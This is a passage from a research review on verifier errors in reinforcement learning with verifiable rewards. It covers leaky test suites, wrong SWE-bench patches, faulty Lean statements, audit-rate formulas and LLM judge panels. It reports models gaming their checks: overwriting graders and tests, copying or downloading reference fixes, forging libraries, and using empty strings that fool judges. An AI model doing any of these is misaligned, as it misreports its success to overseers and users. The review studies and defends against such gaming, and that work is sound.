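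Designers usually know something that the record leaves out, such as the fact that a lone bracket doesn't answer a mathematics question. An audit supplies such knowledge systematically by checking whether a sample of the passing responses is actually correct.

Simply training the model away from the false passes that an audit finds may also make correct responses rarer, because the same parameters produce both. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* therefore removes the part of this correction that would change how fast the pass rate grows. If the verifier never fails a correct response, any probability that the correction takes from false passes must then go to correct responses, since they are the only other responses that pass.

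The paper tests this with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on the task of replacing each digit in a sequence according to a rule. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contains a hint that gets those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so an answer that copies the hint passes. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on examples that were 30% correct, 30% false passes and 40% failures.

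After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's responses passed on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every passing response, 97.2% were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of the passing responses lowered this to 95.2%.

This recovery is striking, but the conditions were favourable because the audits were always right, there was only one obvious way to cheat, and the verifier had no false negatives. The method's guarantee also assumes that audits cover every false pass the model might produce. The experiment suggests that partial coverage can work when the errors resemble one another. It provides less evidence about rare or varied errors, which a random sample could easily miss.

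### A leaky test suite that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the mistakes of an existing test suite, whereas researchers designed all of the systematic errors above or made the model more likely to produce them. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps, using the original tests as the verifier in five runs and the additional tests in another five.

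Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, including a rule that the original tests would count as harmless only if the gap on new exercises was clearly below 1.5 percentage points. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained with them did only 0.20 points worse on new exercises, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.75. False passes made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change small enough to be due to chance.

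Some of the extra reward went to code that was actually wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes and concluded that about 48% contained real errors, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest failed the additional tests because of faults in those tests, differences of convention or time limits. In about 12% of groups with at least one pass, every passing attempt was a false pass, so all the positive scores went to programs that the additional tests rejected.

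Yet training did not make these programs more common among the passes. Zhang compared the persistent errors with fresh samples from the untrained models and found that those models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The test suite rewarded errors that the models already made, and there was no sign that training had taught them to target its weaknesses.

A small audit before training could predict where these false passes would occur. Zhang sampled 16 attempts at each exercise and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. On exercises with at least one such attempt, 45.9% of rewarded attempts during training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of all false passes.

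Two other small models gave similar results, and false passes still did not increase in either when Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps, though the results for one of them do not rule out a rise of a few percentage points. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer programs. The results show that this test suite did little harm in these runs, which does not establish that leaky tests are safe in general.

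### Mistakes that work on many problems

Zhang's models produced false passes regularly from the start, but these may have failed to spread because each mistake worked only on its own exercise. "Certainly" and "python" got a pass on every sum, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is usually useless for the next. Even in the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different.

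In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They kept its false-positive rate constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of the probability the model gave to rewarded answers was on wrong ones.

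| Problems that accept the same wrong answer | Share of rewarded answers that were wrong at the end | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem also makes it more likely on others. If the answer fails on those problems, training on them makes it less likely again, but if it passes there too, the rewards reinforce each other. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

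The 16.0% is an average of ten very different runs, and in half of them the share of wrong answers ended below the 13% starting level. With triple the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. So how widely a mistake works seems to affect how much it spreads, but whether it spreads at all also depends on the training settings. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree, since results from a tiny model doing multiplication can't settle the question for large models.

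It fits Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion from their survey of 58 studies, that the harm from an error depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find and repeat it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports the same division in a single set of experiments, where random noise weakened learning but policies exploited both verifiers that accepted too much. Errors that a policy can't exploit may still do harm. Zhu and Kang used an answer key containing wrong answers that the model had given earlier. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

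An error rate measured before training therefore doesn't show whether the errors share a pattern, and it can become outdated as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the model's own responses, at the start and end of training. They found that researchers disagree about which to reduce first. Some advise keeping false positives as low as possible, while others advise maximising *J*, which gives both kinds of error equal weight.

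The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most concerned mathematics. Egashira and colleagues saw the same three outcomes in a 32-billion-parameter model, but trained it for only 250 steps. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents, which carry out long tasks using tools and files and may be able to alter the check itself.

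## Gaming of test suites, proof checkers and graders

The exercises in Zhang's leaky-test experiment take only a few lines of Python to solve. Coding agents now change whole software projects, and the usual verifier is a set of tests that the project's own programmers wrote.

SWE-bench is a widely used collection of such tasks. Each comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. A task consists of a copy of a project, a report of a fault (an "issue") and the tests that came with the real fix. The agent sees the issue but not the tests. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and passes if every test succeeds. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks screened by humans. Developers also train models on similar collections, using the test result as the reward.

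### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch, the fix the project adopted. The 49 tasks, taken from SWE-bench Verified, came from only two projects. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 of them (22.4%), while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

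Gupta and Joshi's survey gives 28.5% for this audit, a figure from its first version. Rajan later ran each supposed exploit against the reference patch and found that for three of the 14 tasks in that count, the only passing "exploits" were correct fixes. Attackers told to cheat often solve the problem instead. Both models were shown part of the reference patch as something to avoid, and when Rajan hid it from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix. In that setting, which is closer to training conditions, an exploit passed on 32.0% of tasks.

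Attacks show which wrong patches a test suite can accept, but models that are trying to solve the issue may rarely submit them. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined honest attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, another model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the reference patch would pass. This audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches (31.5%), which lowered the pass rate to 58.2%. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the same 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from 30 leading agents and cut the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

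Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, because two programmers can fix the same bug in different ways. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people inspected 77 patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

The estimate falls steeply as the standard of proof rises. Rajan checked 873 agent-written patches from SWE-smith, whose developers had used them to train another model because the patches passed their tests. The table shows those results alongside the others.

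| Passing patches | What counted against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified (Ma and colleagues) | It failed a new test that the reference passed | 31.5% |
| 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified (Yu and colleagues) | It failed the strengthened tests | 19.8% |
| SWE-smith training data (Rajan) | It differed from the reference on some input | 60.7% |
| SWE-smith training data (Rajan) | It differed on a case the issue describes | 19.4% |
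| SWE-smith training data (Rajan) | It differed on such a case, and a model reviewer judged it wrong | 6.9% |
| Five leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark (Rajan) | It differed on a stated requirement, and three model reviews judged it wrong | 0.9% |

For DeepSWE, Rajan cites another audit that used different models and a different rule, and refuted 43.5% of passing attempts. A figure for how often tests accept wrong work would therefore mean little without the rule used to produce it. In Rajan's audits of training data and leaderboards, models also made every judgement that a patch was wrong.

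Most of these patches don't look like deliberate gaming. In a further sample of 384 rewarded attempts, Rajan found nine wrong fixes. Seven were incomplete or broke something else, and for the other two, the tests covered only unrelated work. The SWE-smith data did contain some patches made to fit the tests, including one that detected the tests' random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. Training reinforces both kinds of patch, though a trick that fits only one project's tests may not generalise far.

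### What 404 hours of repair achieved

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that a leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks. The copied patches were correct, but they were false positives as a measure of whether the model could write the software itself.

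Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours on the benchmark. With the help of automated audits, the project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution wrote code from the new text alone. The project accepted the repair only if that code passed the hidden tests.

Of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks, 403 had the kind of defect that makes correct solutions fail, such as a test for behaviour not specified in the instruction. Only 56 had defects that make a task too easy, either because the instruction included part of the answer or because the tests checked too little. The engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with weak test suites and wrote no new tests for any of them.

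On the 642 tasks that remained, the best system scored 99.4%. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack a sample of 100 tasks, and in 23 of them an exploit passed the tests. Another 35 had a passing patch whose correctness could not be determined in the audit. These results are less surprising because the repair had mostly dealt with tests that were too strict. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan wrote a further test that the reference patch passes and the exploit fails.

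### Lists in place of rules

Some verifiers check a property that usually accompanies a right answer. In the tasks in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a model has to work out a rule from examples. In a simple case, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier applies the answer to the listed trains and passes it if it gives the right direction for each one. But "train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west" also passes, although it contains no rule and can't be used to predict where a third train would go.

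Renaming the trains exposes the shortcut. Train 0 becomes t1, train 1 becomes t2, and the colours stay the same. The red-car rule still gives the right directions, but the list fails because it has no entry for t1. An answer that passes before the renaming and fails afterwards must depend on the names. The test needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on models whose workings are secret.

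GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks and found a real rule on only 3% of them. The full GPT-5 gave one shortcut and solved half. Across all models, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half. More reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the hard tasks from 8% to 44%, but also raised its total number of shortcuts from none to more than 80. Some of these answers had the form of a rule but just named the individual cars.

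No model trained without RLVR gave a shortcut. That comparison relies partly on guesses about how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models, which definitely had RLVR, gave none either. A training experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* provides better evidence. It compares two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with renamed trains. In the run rewarded by the original check, the model's scores on the two checks diverged after about 250 steps. By step 500 it scored about 3.5 points higher, out of 10, on the original check than on the one with renamed trains. In the other run the gap stayed near zero.

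The repair does not reject any genuine rule, because a rule about colours works whatever the trains are called. The designer could make this repair because they could identify a change to the task that would not break any good answer. Such a change is much harder to think of for an ordinary software issue.

### A proof of the wrong statement

Srivastava and Aggarwal gave formal proof checkers as an example of a verifier that a model cannot trick. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. This establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but the kernel has no access to the ordinary-language problem that someone translated into that statement.

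A formal statement can differ from what its designer meant. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem with a valid proof. Suppose a designer wants to say that *n* − 1 is always less than *n*, and declares *n* to be a natural number. The formal statement is false when *n* is 0, because 0 − 1 is also 0, so no prover can pass. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction and a model can prove the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics.

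Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such defects in five collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings across 13 versions of these collections, which contain about 10,000 problems. For 398 of the findings, the computer could certify a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The rest are warnings that may include false alarms, and the versions overlap, so 4,833 out of 10,000 is not an error rate. The audit also found statements that left out an assumption or dropped half of the question. Some defects raised provers' scores and others lowered them.

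There is less evidence about how often models exploit the gap. The clearest case that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give is a bug in the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, it let a command report success even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three solutions credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter program for checking submitted proofs.

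Translation may be the larger problem when a model does it. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translated answers into Lean statements and then tried to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right.

SWE-Proof tests the same idea on software. It adds a formal specification to each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, stating what the repaired code must do on every permitted input. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the ordinary tests on about 95% of tasks with the correct specification and 85% without one. Some of that gain came from learning which part of the code to change. Requiring a proof as well lowered the average by only 0.9 points.

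When the model had to write its own specification, its success rate did not improve. In a separate test, only about 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by a panel of models. The most common fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour. Code could then satisfy its specification without fixing the issue, much as a patch can pass an incomplete set of tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that even their own specifications rely on checks and audits for the step from ordinary to formal language.

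### Graders that a model can change

A verifier with good tests can still fail if the model can edit them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment where the model can do this and true success is easy to measure. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers to reach the target, using each exactly once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7. It works with two files, one containing the problem and a space for the answer, the other containing the test. The reward is 1 if the test reports success. A separate program, not used in training, checks the answer against the original problem.

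Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. They then took models that had not cheated and trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began cheating within about 100 steps and reached rates of 80% to 90%. In a final test, 96.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were cheats. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same solutions, hardly cheated.

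The data contained examples of cheating because Khalifa and colleagues had followed the common practice of keeping only solutions that pass the test, and the cheating solutions had passed. A filter that uses the same faulty check as the reward cannot remove the behaviour that the reward will later reinforce. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering by true success did remove the inherited cheating.

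The imitation also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B replaced the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the problem to match a sum it could do. Khalifa and colleagues found that the cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems, where models wrote code that only reproduced the answers in the visible tests. Rajan cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) among the evidence that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can lead to broader misbehaviour.

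A model that fails at tampering early in training may still learn to do it later. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model tried to overwrite its grader and failed, went back to honest attempts, and later succeeded in overwriting it. By the end it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of problems. This return to tampering happened most readily when rewards for honest attempts were scarce.

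Outside training, leading models also find ways around graders. In SWE-Bench Pro V2's tests with an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the project it was supposed to repair in 25. With the network closed, a few agents that could not download a library forged one. The forged libraries were not part of the patch, so the agents passed the tests in their own workspace but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy and ran the tests on it.

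Grading in a clean copy is a good fix because it removes access without making the tests stricter. Other results suggest that closing off access need not hurt performance much. In Gupta and Joshi's benchmark of 13 leading models using software tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate unchanged.

### Finding faults before training

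Designers can look for a verifier's mistakes before a model learns to exploit them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) uses fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of awkward inputs. The inputs here are answers the designer already knows are right or wrong. The designer runs each answer through the verifier under test and a stricter one, then examines the answers that only the first accepts.

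Ray tried this on three verifiers with deliberate bugs. They accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong requests to software tools and 56% of wrong programs. The mathematics verifier took the first number in the response as the answer. Requiring a marked final answer reduced its false positives from 100 out of 120 to 28, and comparing numbers more precisely removed the rest. For programs, ignoring printed text and adding hidden tests eliminated the false positives. These results apply only to the faults that Ray thought to generate.

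The faults were easy to find without seeing the verifier's code. A simple search through a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit in the mathematics verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 runs, and training makes many thousands of attempts.

Ray also tested existing software. One popular mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers, but the stricter one could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for the other. This did no harm here, but it could if a model wrote correct answers in formats the stricter checker cannot read.

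### Stricter tests and the work they reject

Wu and colleagues point out that if a patch must pass every test, adding a test can only shrink the set of patches that pass. Extra tests can therefore remove false positives (wrong patches that pass) but not false negatives (correct patches that fail), and a badly written test creates new false negatives. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference patch. Yu and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale before their main evaluation, when new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required something specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests.

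Suppose 100 attempts produce 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones. A lenient test suite passes all 60 correct patches and 12 wrong ones, while a strict suite passes 45 correct patches and 2 wrong ones.

| Suite | Correct patches passed | Wrong patches passed | Passes that are correct | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 83% | 0.70 |
| Strict | 45 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 96% | 0.70 |

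Youden's index, the difference between the two pass rates, is the same for both suites, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The lenient suite is more dangerous if the 12 wrong patches it passes share a trick that works on other tasks. If those patches contain unrelated mistakes, the strict suite may do more harm because it rejects a quarter of the correct patches.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench. Two models examined every requirement the tests placed on a fix. If either flagged a requirement as possibly unfair, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix on that point. The requirement counted as unfair only if the tests rejected the patch and the models judged it a reasonable reading of the issue.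 By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed on 33.

Tasks with faulty tests often looked the hardest. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that the untrained model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A pass rate of zero may therefore mean that the test is faulty.

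Unfair tests can also reward the wrong skill. One issue asked for a warning message without saying what it should contain, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the real project. All eight attempts in a group added a warning, and two passed, both by reproducing that sentence. Four of the others failed only because of their wording. GRPO then reinforced the two passing attempts, even though the task had never shown the model the required sentence.

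Egashira and colleagues found systematic false negatives fairly harmless, because models learned to avoid the rejected format. A coding agent can't adapt this way when the missing requirement appears in neither the issue nor the project. Zhang and colleagues repaired some tasks by adding the requirement to the issue and removed others. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 audited tasks and compared it with the same model trained on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, though the scores of individual runs overlapped on both benchmarks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common precaution that takes less work, brought no such gain.

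Making the tests stricter had less effect. On the audited tasks, 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong, under a conservative rule that counted a patch as wrong only if it was shown to break something. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of these false positives. The average scores changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. But the two benchmarks have lenient tests of their own, so the scores could not be used to tell whether the model now wrote fewer wrong patches that pass. The result is a reason to fix unfair tests first in a collection like this one, but it is weak evidence that false positives are harmless, especially as the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks.

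A filter can also be accurate about what it accepts and still reject most of the good solutions. Wu and colleagues report an experiment that used generated tests to choose among patches. Of the patches the filter kept, 47.8% satisfied the benchmark, but it rejected four-fifths of all the patches that would have satisfied it.

The safest procedure in these studies is to run each new test on the reference patch and on the exploit it should block, and to keep the test only if the reference passes and the exploit fails. Rajan found that asking a model whether a test would work was a poor substitute. The model reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later used actual runs to decide which tests to keep, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. This procedure checks each test against only one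 correct solution, the reference, so a new test could still reject others.

### How often to audit

An alternative to perfecting the check is to inspect some of the attempts that pass. Suppose cheating always gets past the verifier and earns 1, unless an audit catches it, in which case it earns −*L*. If the designer audits a share *a* of passes and an audit never misses, cheating earns on average

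(1 − *a*) − *aL* = 1 − *a*(1 + *L*).

Honest work that succeeds with probability *s* earns *s* on average. Cheating stops paying when

*a* > (1 − *s*)/(1 + *L*).

| Honest success rate | No penalty (*L* = 0) | *L* = 1 | *L* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 48.5% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1.4% |

The first column shows the lowest audit rates that suffice under a pure pass/fail reward, because that reward can't score a detected cheat below the 0 that an honest failure gets. A penalty below 0 is a third reward value, like the penalty that discourages guessing. On a problem that a model solves 30% of the time, adding this third value cuts the necessary audit rate from 70% to 35% or 10%, depending on the size of the penalty.

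The formula also explains why cheating concentrates on hard tasks. GPT-5 Nano found a real rule on 3% of the hardest train problems, and at that success rate a designer who doesn't penalize cheating would have to audit almost everything. A model gains less from cheating as it gets better at solving the task honestly. An audit rate that is high enough for easy problems may therefore be far too low for hard ones, so it makes sense to audit passes on hard problems more often.

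Because real audits miss some cheats, the required audit rate rises to (1 − *s*)/[*d*(1 + *L*)], where *d* is the probability that an audit catches a cheat. If audits miss half of the cheats and *s* is 0.3, the rate doubles to 70% for *L* = 1 and 20% for *L* = 6. With no penalty it would be 140%, so cheating would be profitable even if every pass were audited.

A larger penalty makes rare audits effective, but it also makes false accusations more harmful. Suppose the designer audits every pass, sets *L* at 6, and wrongly penalizes one honest success in five. An honest success earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 on average, so the model would do better to fail on purpose. An auditor that relied on repair tests like Rajan's, without first running them on the reference patch, could easily be that inaccurate.

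GRPO also weakens large penalties, because a single reward of −6 greatly increases the group's standard deviation, which shrinks every score. In a group of four cheating and four honest attempts with *s* = 0.3 and *L* = 6, cheating stops gaining on honest work at an audit rate of about 25%, compared with 10% in the formula.

Audits also have to begin while some attempts are still honest. If all eight attempts in a group cheat and an audit catches one, GRPO gives that attempt a relative score of −2.65 and each of the other seven +0.38. The scores add up to zero whatever the size of the penalty. Training doesn't make cheating as a whole less likely, because the group contains no honest attempt to reinforce.

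## Model judges and majority votes as the check

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving medical advice, have no answer key or tests. For these, developers often use a language model, and sometimes several, as the verifier. When several models judge an attempt, they vote on whether it passes, so the result about two outcomes can apply directly.

Suppose three judges score an attempt from 0 to 10, and it passes if the mean is at least 6. Their honest scores are 7, 7 and 5, so the mean is 6.33 and the attempt passes. The third judge can make it fail by reporting 0 instead of 5, which lowers the mean to 4.67. The other two can reverse that by reporting 10 each, which raises the mean to 6.67. Once every judge reports either 0 or 10, each score is just a pass or fail vote. A pass mark of 6 then works like majority rule, because two 10s are enough, and a pass mark of 7 works like unanimity,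 because all three judges must report 10.

With pass/fail ballots and majority rule, the attempt passes by two votes to one. The third judge cannot change that, and either of the others could only get a worse result by switching, so no judge gains by misreporting. The judges could also keep their scores and use the median instead of the mean. The median of 7, 7 and 5 is 7, and it stays at 7 if the third judge reports 0. A median of at least 6 means at least two judges gave at least 6, so this is equivalent to majority rule.

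Majority rule also limits the effect of one faulty judge. If two judges give a poor answer 5 and a third mistakenly gives it 10, the answer passes on the mean score but fails on a majority vote. For panels of language models, this may be more useful than protection against strategic voting, since a model judge is unlikely to vote strategically unless its training or instructions favour one verdict.

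The guarantee against misreporting assumes that judges care only about the verdict and have a settled preference between pass and fail. Judges who share a goal but have different evidence may vote strategically, as jurors do. Rewarding judges for agreement also breaks the assumption. Suppose a judge gets a reward of 1 for voting with the majority and 0 otherwise, and expects the other two judges to pass an answer that this judge thinks is wrong. An honest vote would get no reward, so the judge does better by voting to pass the answer.

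### Nine judges, about two votes

A strategy-proof vote can still produce a wrong verdict. The argument for a panel's accuracy comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, which requires the judges to make independent errors. If nine independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Now suppose all nine judges get the same tenth of the questions wrong, and on the rest each judge is independently right eight times out of nine. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Adding judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 90%, because they would get the same tenth wrong.

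Researchers measure this loss in effective votes. If *k* judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, their number of effective votes is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

A panel of nine judges has nine effective votes if their errors are uncorrelated and one if they always err together. In the example, the correlation is 0.44 and the panel has 1.98 effective votes. The effective vote count measures how much averaging the votes reduces random variation, so it does not directly give the majority's accuracy.

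*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost the same number for real models. Its nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about what follows from a short text or best explains it. For each question, the answer chosen by a majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

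| Dataset | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points | 2.48 |

On two of the three datasets, the best single judge did better than the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI questions, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never all be wrong at once. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges and estimating each judge's pattern of errors, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap.

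The datasets deliberately include many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the human majority's. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the panel had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, a benchmark for choosing the better of two answers.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers on RewardBench, close to the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. But adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.88 to 3.83 effective votes. Open-weight and leading judges shared fewer errors with each other than judges within each group did. Some of the added judges' independence may come from making errors that the leading judges don't,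 so a panel with more effective votes is not necessarily more accurate.

All these figures describe fixed sets of answers, whereas in training, answers that fool most of the panel can become more common.

### How a policy learns to fool its judge

A policy can learn to game its judge without any information about how the judge works, because training reinforces whatever passes. Empty responses can spread especially easily because they can earn a pass on any question, as "Certainly" could in the arithmetic experiments.

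Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they found this problem when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given a reference answer and had to decide whether each response matched it. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the judge passed them even though they consisted of stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one.

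Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses of this kind, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on a benchmark of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Acceptance of the most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
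| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Hardened 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A larger judge was not always safer, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted far more empty responses than the seven-billion-parameter one.

Zhao and colleagues made the hardened judge by taking 20,000 model-written solutions, keeping only the first sentence of each, and labelling these fragments as failures. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined set. On a second benchmark, the hardened judge still accepted one of the ten responses 2.9% of the time. Its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed closely with people's, so it had not simply learned to reject more. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the test was offline, and no policy was trained against the hardened judge.

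Majority voting was not a reliable defence in these tests and sometimes made the problem worse. The jury theorem may explain why. When independent votes are each more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each of nine independent judges accepts an empty response 70% of the time, a majority accepts it 90% of the time.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested a hardened Qwen3-30B judge by using it to train a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Each run produced 8,000 responses, and a run counted as collapsed if the judge wrongly passed at least 200 of them. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on a set of easier school problems. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the wrongly passed responses were empty.

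Gupta and Joshi then fine-tuned the judge on right answers, wrong answers and short strings that had fooled judges like it. None of the 20 runs with the fine-tuned judge collapsed. On the competition problems, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the share of passes that were correct rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. A few runs with very high counts raised the 655 average. The median fell from 168 to 40, so the typical improvement was smaller, though still large.

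After hardening, about one in eight of the judge's passes was still wrong. By a rough automatic measure, the policy's accuracy was 19.0%, compared with 15.4% without hardening. In a separate test, Li and colleagues searched for new strings and found some that fooled a hardened version of another judge on about 12% of prompts.

The danger also depended on the policy and the judge. A seven-billion-parameter policy solved more problems honestly, and the original judge wrongly passed only 96 to 191 of its responses per run. When the small policy was paired with a different judge, all five runs collapsed in a new way. The policy left its solutions unfinished, and the judge made up the missing answers and approved them.

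A graded reward might not have prevented these failures. When Li and colleagues gave similar strings to a reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5, the share of poor responses that scored at least 4 rose from 37.7% to 80.9%.

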